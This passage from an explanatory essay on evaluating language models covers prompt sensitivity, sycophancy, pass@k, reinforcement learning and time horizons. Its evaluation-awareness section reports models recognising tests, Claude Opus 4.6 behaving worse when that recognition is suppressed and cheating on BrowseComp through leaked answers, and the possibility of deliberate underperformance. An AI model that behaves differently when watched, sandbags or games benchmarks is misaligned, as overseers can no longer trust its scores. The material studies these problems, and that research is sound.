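| Plural | Singular | 40.8% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 61.8% |
| Plural | Plural | 91.8% | 19.2% | 15.8% | 53.7% |

With two examples, Chinchilla made fewer errors than people on every type of sentence, even when Lampinen used people's results from the whole experiment instead of only their first encounters. A model a tenth of the size also did better than people after the same examples. People were not clearly better than chance on their first encounter with the hardest types, despite the practice. They may have improved during the experiment, but each person saw the hardest type only five times and the trend was not statistically significant.

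The model got 91.8% of the hardest sentences wrong, far more than the 50% expected from random guessing. It made no errors when all three nouns were plural. Together, these results suggest that the model was heavily biased towards plural verbs. Lampinen points out that a fixed bias of this kind would cause the most errors on difficult sentences, where the model is otherwise less confident.

The results for the outer verb, which agrees with the first noun, fit this explanation. When the first noun was singular and the inner one plural, eight examples cut errors from about 75% to about 9%. But when the first noun was plural and the other two were singular and plural, as they are in the example sentence, errors rose from 3.7% to 21.3%. The examples therefore seem to have worked partly by weakening the model's preference for plurals, and probably not just by improving its grammar in general.

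To check whether the examples had taught the model the skill being tested, Lampinen tried eight examples with no nesting, such as "The dancer is talented, so the choreographers are interested." The model still made far fewer errors than people on the hardest type, and replacing these examples with nested ones reduced its errors only a little further. Sentences without nesting are unlikely to have taught the model to handle nesting. More plausibly, they showed it what kind of text this was. Chinchilla had learned from the internet, which includes hurried forum posts and jokes about bad grammar, and the beginning of a sentence alone gives little indication that careful grammar should follow.

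Plain instructions were much less useful. When Lampinen told the model that it was about to take part in a study of language comprehension and should use correct grammar, its results barely changed, though the instruction would have been clear to a person. Presenting the sentences as examples from the linguist Noam Chomsky reduced its errors considerably, although it remained worse than chance on the hardest type. Later models have been trained extensively to follow instructions, so they would probably benefit more from them.

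This evidence is good enough to reject the earlier conclusion that such models can't process nested sentences as reliably as people can. Searches of Chinchilla's training data also found none of the test sentences, so memory is an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence about recursion itself. A rule such as "agree with the noun straight after *that the*" would give the right inner verb every time without any grasp of the structure. Chinchilla was probably not relying on exactly that rule, because its errors on the hardest type rose from 15.8% to 38.7% when Lampinen added another layer at the start of the sentence, and the rule would have worked just as well there. But the same rise shows that the model's ability has limits. (People made more errors than this even without the extra layer.)

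The comparison was still unequal, because the people looked for grammatical mistakes in Italian while Chinchilla chose between English verbs. Chinchilla was also trained on far more text than any person has encountered, so its success doesn't settle whether people need an innate capacity for grammar to learn it from what they hear.

A few examples don't always close the gap. Lampinen describes a later study by Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald that tested whether models apply a category's properties to its members. Examples helped there too, but how much depended on the model and on whether a simpler rule of thumb suggested a different answer.

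### Centaur and the instruction to choose A

Chinchilla could do the task but seemed to be failing because it mistook the task for a different one. A model can also succeed without doing the task its instructions describe.

*Centaur* (2024) presents a language model meant to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. Its developers started with Llama, a general language model, and trained it further on records of people's choices, rewritten as text. The text for one experiment first describes the task, in which the participant has to choose between two options represented by letters and can win or lose a point. It then goes through the trials, with feedback such as what the other option would have earned. The trained model's predictions matched human results across a wide range of experiments.

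To test whether Centaur was using the instructions, critics replaced them with an instruction to choose option A. A system that followed the new instruction would always pick A. Centaur mostly kept giving the answers expected under the original task.

The obvious explanation is that Centaur had learned patterns in the trials and answers, and that the instructions made little difference to its choices. It would then have practised on the format, as described in the previous section. The further training may also have weakened an ability to follow such instructions that Llama already had. Giving Llama the same altered prompts would test this.

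People told to choose option A would nearly all choose it, so a good model of people should predict A. The test is therefore fair even though Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, not to follow instructions. It would be unfair only if the claims made for Centaur were limited to experiments like those in its training data. Centaur would still be useful within that limit, but much less general than a model that could simulate human behaviour in any experiment described in words.

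The comparison with people has another weakness. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that the human participants often did a different version of the task, perhaps with pictures or timed displays, and that nobody has given people the text version that Centaur received. It proposes doing so, with 90% of the material for practice and 10% for the test. That would be impractical with the whole dataset, but even a few experiments would show whether people behave the same way when they have only the text. If they don't, a close match between Centaur and the original human data would be puzzling, because the model would be reproducing responses to things it never received.

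*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects more broadly that matching people's outputs can't, on its own, distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that doesn't. This is true of every behavioural test, but some are more informative than others. Changing the instruction is also a behavioural test, and it separates two explanations that the original comparison left open.

### Wording, format and marking

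In many cases, a model partly follows an instruction, doing roughly the right task, but its score depends on the wording. Several studies, including one by Sclar and colleagues in 2023, reported that small changes to a prompt could have large effects. In one case, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models on the ARC-Challenge science questions.

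Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this came from how answers were scored. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompts per benchmark that differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for the answer. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared two scoring methods. *Likelihood scoring*, like cloze scoring, checks which option the model gives the highest probability. In the other method, the model writes an answer and a second language model judges whether it matches the answer key.

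With likelihood scoring, Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged written answers to the same questions, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

Hua and colleagues also measured how well the ranking of the models under one prompt agreed with the ranking under another, where 1 means that the order was always the same. These are the averages for the four open models that they scored in both ways:

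| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Rankings were much more stable with the judge, but they still changed a good deal on GPQA-Diamond. Agreement there rises to 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, perhaps because models that are further apart in performance are less likely to swap places. These numbers are fairly coarse, since with only four models, swapping two neighbours lowers the agreement from 1 to 0.8.

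A strict marking rule seems to be a problem only when it rejects correct answers. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises different ways of writing the same expression. Its rankings were about as stable as the judge's (0.96 in both cases).

They conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. That seems largely right for average scores. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, though, they made the marking more lenient and also let the model answer in its own way. The model wrote an answer in one condition and only assigned probabilities in the other, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

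Averages can also hide changes in individual answers, because the overall percentage hardly moves if about as many answers improve as get worse. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 prompts. The 12 answers were either all right or all wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Random sampling doesn't explain the changes, because the software always picked the most probable next piece of text. These changes don't matter much to someone comparing averages, but a claim that a model "can answer" a particular question needs testing with more than one prompt.

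The result for likelihood scoring also seems to conflict with Hu and Frank's finding that checking probabilities directly revealed more of small models' knowledge. But unlike Hu and Frank's, all of Hua and colleagues' models had been trained to answer users. A model that normally replies in sentences may give a bare letter or option a low probability even when it can answer correctly. The best way to test a model's knowledge therefore seems to depend partly on its training.

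The models Hua and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones can still respond quite differently to different wordings. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed models records of conversations and asked whether each one came from a test or from ordinary use. An earlier study had selected five questions that worked well with GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. When Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model, results improved for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, but hardly at all for GPT-5.4. Someone who used only the original questions would have underestimated some of the models and could not have known which ones.

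GPT-5.4's answers about the same conversations also depended on the question. On tasks from SWE-bench and from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, it answered "test" at least 89% of the time when asked where the conversation came from, but at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind it. These answers may be consistent, since a programming task can come from a benchmark and still look like a practical request for working code. But an evaluator who had asked only the first question would have drawn a very different conclusion about what the model had detected than one who had asked only the second.

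### Recognising a test

Li and colleagues were studying *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, expressed or inferred, that it is being tested. Psychologists have long had a similar concern about people. In 1962, Martin Orne described how participants in an experiment look for clues about its purpose and often adjust their behaviour to fit. He called these clues *demand characteristics*. For example, if researchers ask people to rate their mood before and after a sad film, many will guess that the film is supposed to make them sadder. Some may report feeling sadder for that reason, and their ratings would look the same as those of people the film really saddened.

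Whether it matters that test-takers know they are being tested depends on what the test is for. In the study of nested sentences, people knew they were in an experiment and presumably understood that they should answer correctly, which made their results a better measure of what they could do. But people who know a researcher is watching may not behave as they usually do, which is a problem if the study is meant to measure their usual behaviour. Likewise, recognising a test may help a model show its capability but make its conduct on the test a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere.

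#### How evaluators measure it

The simplest way to check whether a model thinks it is being tested is to read what it writes while it works. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the possibility of a test in up to a third of runs in one set of tests of its conduct, according to Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues also report that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

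A fall in such remarks can therefore be misleading. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.6 did better on this measure than Opus 4.5, but that other analysis suggested the newer model could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

Li and colleagues took another approach. They collected 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, including both conversations and longer tasks in which a model used tools. They then had a model read each record and answer up to five questions about it, such as whether the requester already seemed to know what a good response would look like. The record's score was the proportion of answers that pointed to a test.

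They summarise the results with *AUROC*, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary record, with ties counting as half. A model that can't tell them apart gets 0.5, and one that always ranks them correctly gets 1. Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from OpenAI and Google reached 0.83 and 0.87, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

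In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for tasks where the model acted with tools. The 2026 study used different records and questions, so the difference between 0.83 and its 0.89 doesn't measure one year's progress. The comparison between older and newer models within the 2026 study is better evidence that recognition is improving.

Asking a model whether something is a test may itself make the model more likely to answer that it is. AUROC partly corrects for this because it depends only on the order of the records' scores, which doesn't change if the question raises them all by the same amount. The correction fails if the question mainly raises the scores of ordinary conversations that look a little odd. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they have no check on whether the models answer honestly.

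The choice of ordinary records also matters. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations in which one of the six had written the replies. All the judges tended to rate conversations with Claude models as more like ordinary use. The average score was 0.41 for conversations with Claude, 0.53 for GPT and 0.60 for Gemini, although none of these conversations came from a test. Which model had written the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. A study with many Claude conversations in its ordinary set could therefore make models look better at recognising tests than they are. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under study, and developed a statistical correction for cases where this isn't possible.

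They regard their results as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves. A model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted, and one that can may still never consider the question while taking the test.

A third way is to examine the model's internal activity, which doesn't require asking it anything. Researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from this activity whether a prompt came from a test. According to Li and colleagues, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found a signal in Llama-3.3-70B that distinguishes test prompts from others. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the signal gets stronger with size across 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found it in all six models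 it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

A probe that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary prompts may be picking up differences in style, length or subject. Its success shows that information about the difference is present inside the model, but not that the model treats the prompt as a test or that this affects its answer. To find out whether the answer is affected, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the answer changes.

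#### Effects on conduct

Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity for pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one stating that the model was undergoing testing through a simulated conversation and one stating that it was just having a conversation. They subtracted one record from the other to get a pattern associated with testing, then suppressed that pattern while running Anthropic's usual tests of conduct. As a control, they also suppressed patterns from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

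Suppressing the pattern from the testing pair made the model mention tests less often and behave moderately worse, particularly by cooperating more with harmful instructions and attempts at misuse. Its rate of bad behaviour rose above the normal rate for Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The irrelevant patterns had much smaller effects, so interfering with the model probably wasn't enough on its own to cause the change. However, other patterns meant to represent evaluation awareness also had much smaller effects, and most of the other tests of conduct changed little.

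Anthropic gives two explanations. One is that Opus 4.6 may behave better when it recognises a test, in which case the tests make its ordinary conduct look somewhat better than it is. The other is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests. People who want help with a crime often invent unlikely stories, and so do people who write tests. If the model uses the same internal signal for both, suppressing it would also make the model worse at spotting real misuse, and the original test results would be a fair guide to its conduct. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Testing the model on ordinary requests that involve real misuse but look nothing like a test might help.

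#### Effects on capability scores

Much less is known about capability scores, partly because models recognise most benchmarks as tests, which leaves evaluators few unrecognised ones for comparison. In Li and colleagues' study, three of the newest models classified records from several benchmarks as tests more than 83% of the time on average. This is unsurprising, since a graduate-level chemistry question with four lettered options looks like an exam. A high rate of recognition is not in itself a reason to distrust a score, because knowing that a question comes from an exam doesn't supply the answer if the question has to be answered from knowledge.

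A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous capability, although Anthropic found no clear case of this in the Opus 4.6 records it reviewed. Anthropic also suppressed the model's evaluation awareness during LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological research, and found no evidence that the model had been holding back. These findings are somewhat reassuring about one kind of test, but Anthropic describes the investigation as preliminary.

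A model that recognises a test can score higher if it has a way to look for the answers. BrowseComp contains 1,266 questions that a model can answer only by searching the web, often at length. In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of Claude Opus 4.6's evaluation awareness on this benchmark. Li and colleagues cite it as an example of a model cheating by exploiting its knowledge that the task is an evaluation.

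Anthropic then improved its method for detecting answers that the model had reached in an unintended way, and corrected its published scores. It did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to that model's system card. In the multi-agent set-ups, one copy of the model divides the work among others.

| Model and set-up | Original score | Corrected score | Newly detected cases | Still correct when re-run |
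|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Not re-run |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Not re-run |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | 5 |

All four corrections were smaller than one percentage point, so these cases barely inflated the scores. But the corrections include only the cases that the earlier method had missed. They also cover every kind of unintended solution, so they don't show how often the model had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp.

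For the set-ups with several agents, Anthropic blocked the web pages that had leaked answers and ran the questions again. Opus 4.6 then answered eight of its 11 questions correctly, and Sonnet 4.6 five. An unintended solution was therefore poor evidence either way about whether the model could find the answer by searching. With one agent, Anthropic simply marked the newly detected answers wrong, though the model might have been able to answer some of those questions properly too.

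## Repetition: one attempt, many attempts and asking again

In Jean Piaget's number conservation task, a researcher shows a child a row of red counters opposite a matching row of blue ones and asks whether the rows have the same number. Once the child agrees that they do, the researcher spreads one row out and asks again. *Cognitive Development* (Gelman, 1978) uses this task as an example of how inept young children look on standard tests. Children of five or younger answer very differently from adults, but by seven or eight they answer much as adults do. Piaget thought this was because the younger children don't yet understand that moving the counters leaves their number unchanged.

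In 1974, Susan Rose and Marion Blank tried leaving out the first question. Some six-year-olds gave a judgement both before and after the change, as in the standard task, and others only afterwards. The children who answered once made fewer errors.

One explanation is that children take the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Adults often repeat a question when a child has got it wrong. Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac (2012), in *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?*, give the example of a parent who asks "Did you wash your hands?", hears "Yes", sees that it isn't true and asks again. A child who has learned this pattern may change a correct answer despite understanding conservation.

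Some later studies found the one-question version easier, and others did not. Baucal and his colleagues tested the explanation more directly with 104 Serbian schoolchildren aged seven and eight. In the standard task, the researcher poured juice from one of two identical glasses into a taller, thinner one. In a modified task, the new glass had the same shape as the old one, so the juice looked the same after pouring. Even so, 58 of the 104 children changed their answer when the researcher repeated the question.

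That is a surprisingly large number, and misunderstanding conservation can't easily explain it. The repeated question may be only part of the explanation, since a child might also assume that an adult who pours juice from one glass to another has a reason. But social cues don't account for all the failures on the standard task. Of the 46 children who kept their answer in the modified task, 28 still failed the standard one. Rose and Blank's result is therefore a good reason to distrust some failures on Piaget's task, but not to assume that every child who fails understands conservation.

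How children respond to a repeated question also depends on whether they know the answer. In *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall* (2006), 136 children watched a presentation and a week later answered 20 questions three times each. They were more likely to change their answers to questions they had no way of answering. In a similar study by Memon, children remembered more when the interviewer repeated open questions, but became slightly less accurate when the interviewer repeated closed ones.

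### "Are you sure?"

Asking a language model "Are you sure?" may give it the same kind of hint. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with the user *sycophancy*, and often measure it by how many answers the model changes after a challenge.

Models seem to acquire much of this tendency when developers train them to hold conversations. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Three base models mostly kept their answers. Models with further training gave up more than half of the correct answers they had been least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most certain of. The change had already appeared after the stage in which models learn from example conversations. This looks a little like children learning what adults mean when they repeat a question,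 although base models may also just be worse at treating the challenge as part of a conversation.

How often models change their answers also depends on how the challenge is worded. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine. The models changed 4% to 11% of their judgements when the user replied "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer", and 15% to 34% when the user claimed that the opposite was true. On average, 19.4% of all judgements went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. Those rates imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3 points from a separate single-question test, so the size of the drop is unclear.

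A change of answer may also be a correction. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured corrections and abandoned answers separately in four small open models. Each model first chose a letter without any reasoning. The user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model could write a reply of limited length before choosing again. Lee set the limit in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

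| Model and benchmark | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

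Challenging the Qwen models seemed to make no difference or do slight harm when their replies were short. It helped when the replies were longer, mainly because the models corrected many more of their mistakes.

If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak.

Accuracy rises only when a is below c/(c + k). For OLMo-2 on ARC-Challenge, that threshold is 74.2%, and the model started at 76.6%. It corrected wrong answers at almost three times the rate at which it abandoned right ones, but it started with so many more right answers than wrong ones that its accuracy fell, though the fall is within the margin of error. At the same rates, a challenge would have raised its accuracy on a harder benchmark where it started below 74.2%.

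Lee's results are good evidence that a short reply limit can make a model look less able to correct itself, but weaker evidence that the challenge caused the corrections. The model gave its first answer without reasoning and its second with up to 1,024 tokens of it, so it might have improved just as much if the user had politely asked it to explain its answer. Lee doesn't report testing this.

A model that changes its answer after a user challenges it may be reacting to the challenge or to being asked again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used a control to separate these causes. They replayed a question, the model's answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. In the control, they deleted only the user's line. The control was necessary because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on long arithmetic problems even when nobody had challenged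 it.

One study tested eleven commercial models on 240 short moral stories, comparing user replies that asserted the opposite verdict with replies that only disputed the model's answer. For ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of reply were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. Asserting the opposite verdict fairly confidently raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38.1 points, while mildly disputing its answer raised the rate by only 4.7. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Which of these two models looks more sycophantic therefore depends on the kind of reply used in the test.

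Like the children in the eyewitness study, models changed their answers more when they had been unsure. The opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of changes by 25.5 points overall, but by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its earlier verdicts had varied most. It also raised the rate by 17.5 points on stories where all 21 earlier verdicts had agreed, so uncertainty wasn't the only reason.

The moral stories had no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both changed their answers under pressure, but only Sonnet 4.6 was mostly correcting itself. When challenged, it often redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of control replies but in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges, and at least 84% of those replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without recalculating, and when the user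 asserted the opposite answer, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

A model that changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones won't necessarily become more accurate. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), models changed up to 50% of their initially wrong answers over repeated turns and about 10% of their initially right ones, yet Claude's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell. Each question has ten options, so a model can easily replace one wrong answer with another.

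### What repeated attempts test

Asking "are you sure?" is a form of *dependent repetition*, in which the model sees its earlier attempt, or feedback on it, before trying again. This tests whether the model can use that information, for example to find its own mistake or to fix a program after reading an error message. The type of feedback matters a lot, because an error message gives information about the problem, while "are you sure?" mostly gives information about the user. If a model succeeds on the fifth attempt after four detailed error messages, it can solve the problem with that help, which may be what a programmer wants to know. This doesn't show that the model could have solved it alone in five attempts.

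In *independent repetition*, the evaluator starts each attempt from scratch, so the model can't see its earlier attempts. This tests how reliably the model solves the problem, and whether it can solve it at all.

*Selected repetition* adds a step that chooses one answer from several attempts. The selector might take the most common answer or use a *verifier*, such as a program that tests each solution. The score then measures the model and the selector together. For example, if a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, nine independent attempts will include the right answer about 99% of the time. A perfect verifier would select it whenever it appeared, but a majority vote would be right only about 27% of the time, and more attempts would make the vote worse. If the wrong answers were spread over many options, the right answer would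 usually be the most common one, and voting would work well.

### At least one success or all successes

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at an item succeeds. An evaluator could make exactly k attempts and check whether any succeeded, but the result would depend heavily on luck. A better method is to make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

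pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If there are fewer than k wrong attempts, no such group exists and the estimate is 1. The evaluator then averages the result over all the items.

For example, suppose three of ten attempts are correct and k is 2. Of the 45 ways to choose two attempts, 21 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The formula above is unbiased. Using the success rate of 0.3 to calculate 1 − 0.7² gives 0.51, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

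The probability that all k attempts succeed, sometimes written pass^k, has a similar estimate:

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

In the same example, 3 of the 45 pairs contain two correct answers, so the estimate is about 0.07. The estimates 0.07, 0.30 and 0.53 all come from the same ten attempts.

The difference can be much larger for a whole benchmark. Suppose that two models both have an average accuracy of 50%. Model A always solves the same half of the items and never solves the rest. Model B solves every item half the time. With eight attempts at each item, the results are:

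| | Average accuracy | At least one success in eight | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The numbers for model B come from 1 − 0.5⁸ and 0.5⁸. Most real models will be somewhere between the two. They will almost always solve some items, almost never solve others, and solve the rest on some attempts but not others.

Which model is better depends on the use. A programmer who can automatically test eight solutions and keep one that works would prefer model B. A company that receives the same few requests every day would prefer model A if those requests all fall in the half that model A can solve. An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous capability should worry more about model B, because a malicious user can try repeatedly and may need only one success.

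A high all-attempts score can still be misleading about reliability across different tasks. Either model would have about a 0.4% chance of solving all of eight randomly picked items. Model A's consistency only helps a user who knows which items it can solve.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Many recent reasoning models owe part of their success to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes outputs like the correct ones more likely. This often raises average scores a lot. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether this training lets models solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve.

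They compared models before and after the training, mainly on mathematics but also on programming and problems with images. The mathematics models had between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, the trained model's accuracy on its own training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while its pass@256 fell.

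The number of attempts can change which model scores higher. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the original model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and that training raises this to 90% on seven of them but lowers it to zero on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 63% and the original 5%. With 256 attempts, the original model will almost certainly solve all ten at least once, while the trained model can never solve more than seven. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. After training, the model solved more problems nearly every time and fewer only occasionally, but there were also more that it never solved.

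They concluded that the training they studied made existing solutions easier to reach without adding new kinds of reasoning. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. The original models also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its original at every k they tested. This fits Wang and Heckel's finding, described earlier, that models trained this way kept their lead after equal preparation.

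One objection is that many attempts reward lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 1,024. A model that could narrow the answer down to 50 possibilities and guessed among them would almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. Lucky guesses would help an original model whose outputs vary more than they would help a trained model that keeps repeating the same answer.

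Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the original model solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. For the trained model, 23 out of 25 did. On AIME24, the count was five out of six for the original model, excluding one ambiguous case, and four out of six for the trained model. They also found the same change of order in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing is very unlikely to work. These checks make it hard to dismiss the result as luck, but the AIME24 check covered only a few problems, and guessing is the biggest worry on that benchmark.

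Wen and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), counting an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They used a language model to check the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original on AIME problems even at large k. This suggests that guessing influenced the results more than the hand checks implied, although the language model could also make mistakes.

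Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported improvements at large k, including on some tasks where the original model had failed on every attempt. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer could eventually overtake the original. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original when the training follows a *curriculum*, meaning that the developer controls the order of the problems.

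Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. If a model would succeed once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 1,024 attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing a success. The problem will probably look impossible for the original model, and training that makes the solution common will seem to have created a new ability, even though the original model would have produced the same solution with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues accept that with an astronomically large number of attempts, k, even random text would contain a correct solution, and they chose values of k that were practical to run. That is reasonable, but it makes their "boundary" of a model's reasoning depend on the number of attempts as well as on the model.

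If we treat a capability as a disposition, we don't have to draw such a boundary. The original and trained models have different probabilities of solving each problem, and pass@k summarises those probabilities differently at different values of k. On that view, Yue and colleagues have strong evidence that the training raised some probabilities and lowered others, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning in general can't produce new abilities. For a user who can make only one attempt, raising the chance of success from 1% to 90% is a large improvement whether or not it counts as a new ability.

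### Reliability in time horizons

The required level of reliability also affects measurements of what models can do on long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*. METR estimates how long each task in a collection takes a skilled person, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

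On METR's original collection of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. Both figures come from the same curve and the same attempts, and both depend on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheats. METR expects the model to fail half the time on tasks as long as the 50% horizon, so that figure does not mean the model can dependably complete half a day's work.

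The gap depends on the steepness of METR's logistic curve, in which each doubling of task length reduces the log-odds of success by the same amount. Going from 27 minutes to 4 hours and 49 minutes takes about 3.4 doublings, over which the odds of success fall from 4:1 (80%) to 1:1 (50%). If the same curve continued to higher levels of reliability, the 95% time horizon would be only about two minutes. That extrapolation is unreliable, because a small error in the slope would change it a lot and even very short tasks can fail for reasons unrelated to their length. The 50% estimate was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes, partly because METR had too few long tasks.

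The choice of level can change which model scores higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes on the same collection, much shorter than Opus 4.5's. But its 80% time horizon was 32 minutes, slightly longer than Opus 4.5's 27. The margins of error are so wide that the difference at 80% could easily be chance. Even so, the 50% figures don't show that Opus 4.5 was more dependable on half-hour tasks.

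A 50% success rate at a given task length could also come from a model like A, which always completes the same half of the tasks, or from one like B, which completes each task half the time. If the model is like B and the user can check the results, three independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 87.5%. If it is like A, trying again would make no difference.

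## Tools, budgets and scoring rules

A model can answer a chemistry question in one reply, but a task that takes a person several hours may need hundreds. The *harness* is the software around a model during a test. It supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits, and on long tasks it also carries out the model's commands, returns the results and determines when to stop.

The harness matters because a language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. It can use information about its earlier steps only if the harness, or the company serving the model, sends that information back. By the fiftieth step, two harnesses can have given the same model very different information to work from.

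### One turn of a game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs several benchmarks, introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation reports that humans can solve every game, though OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

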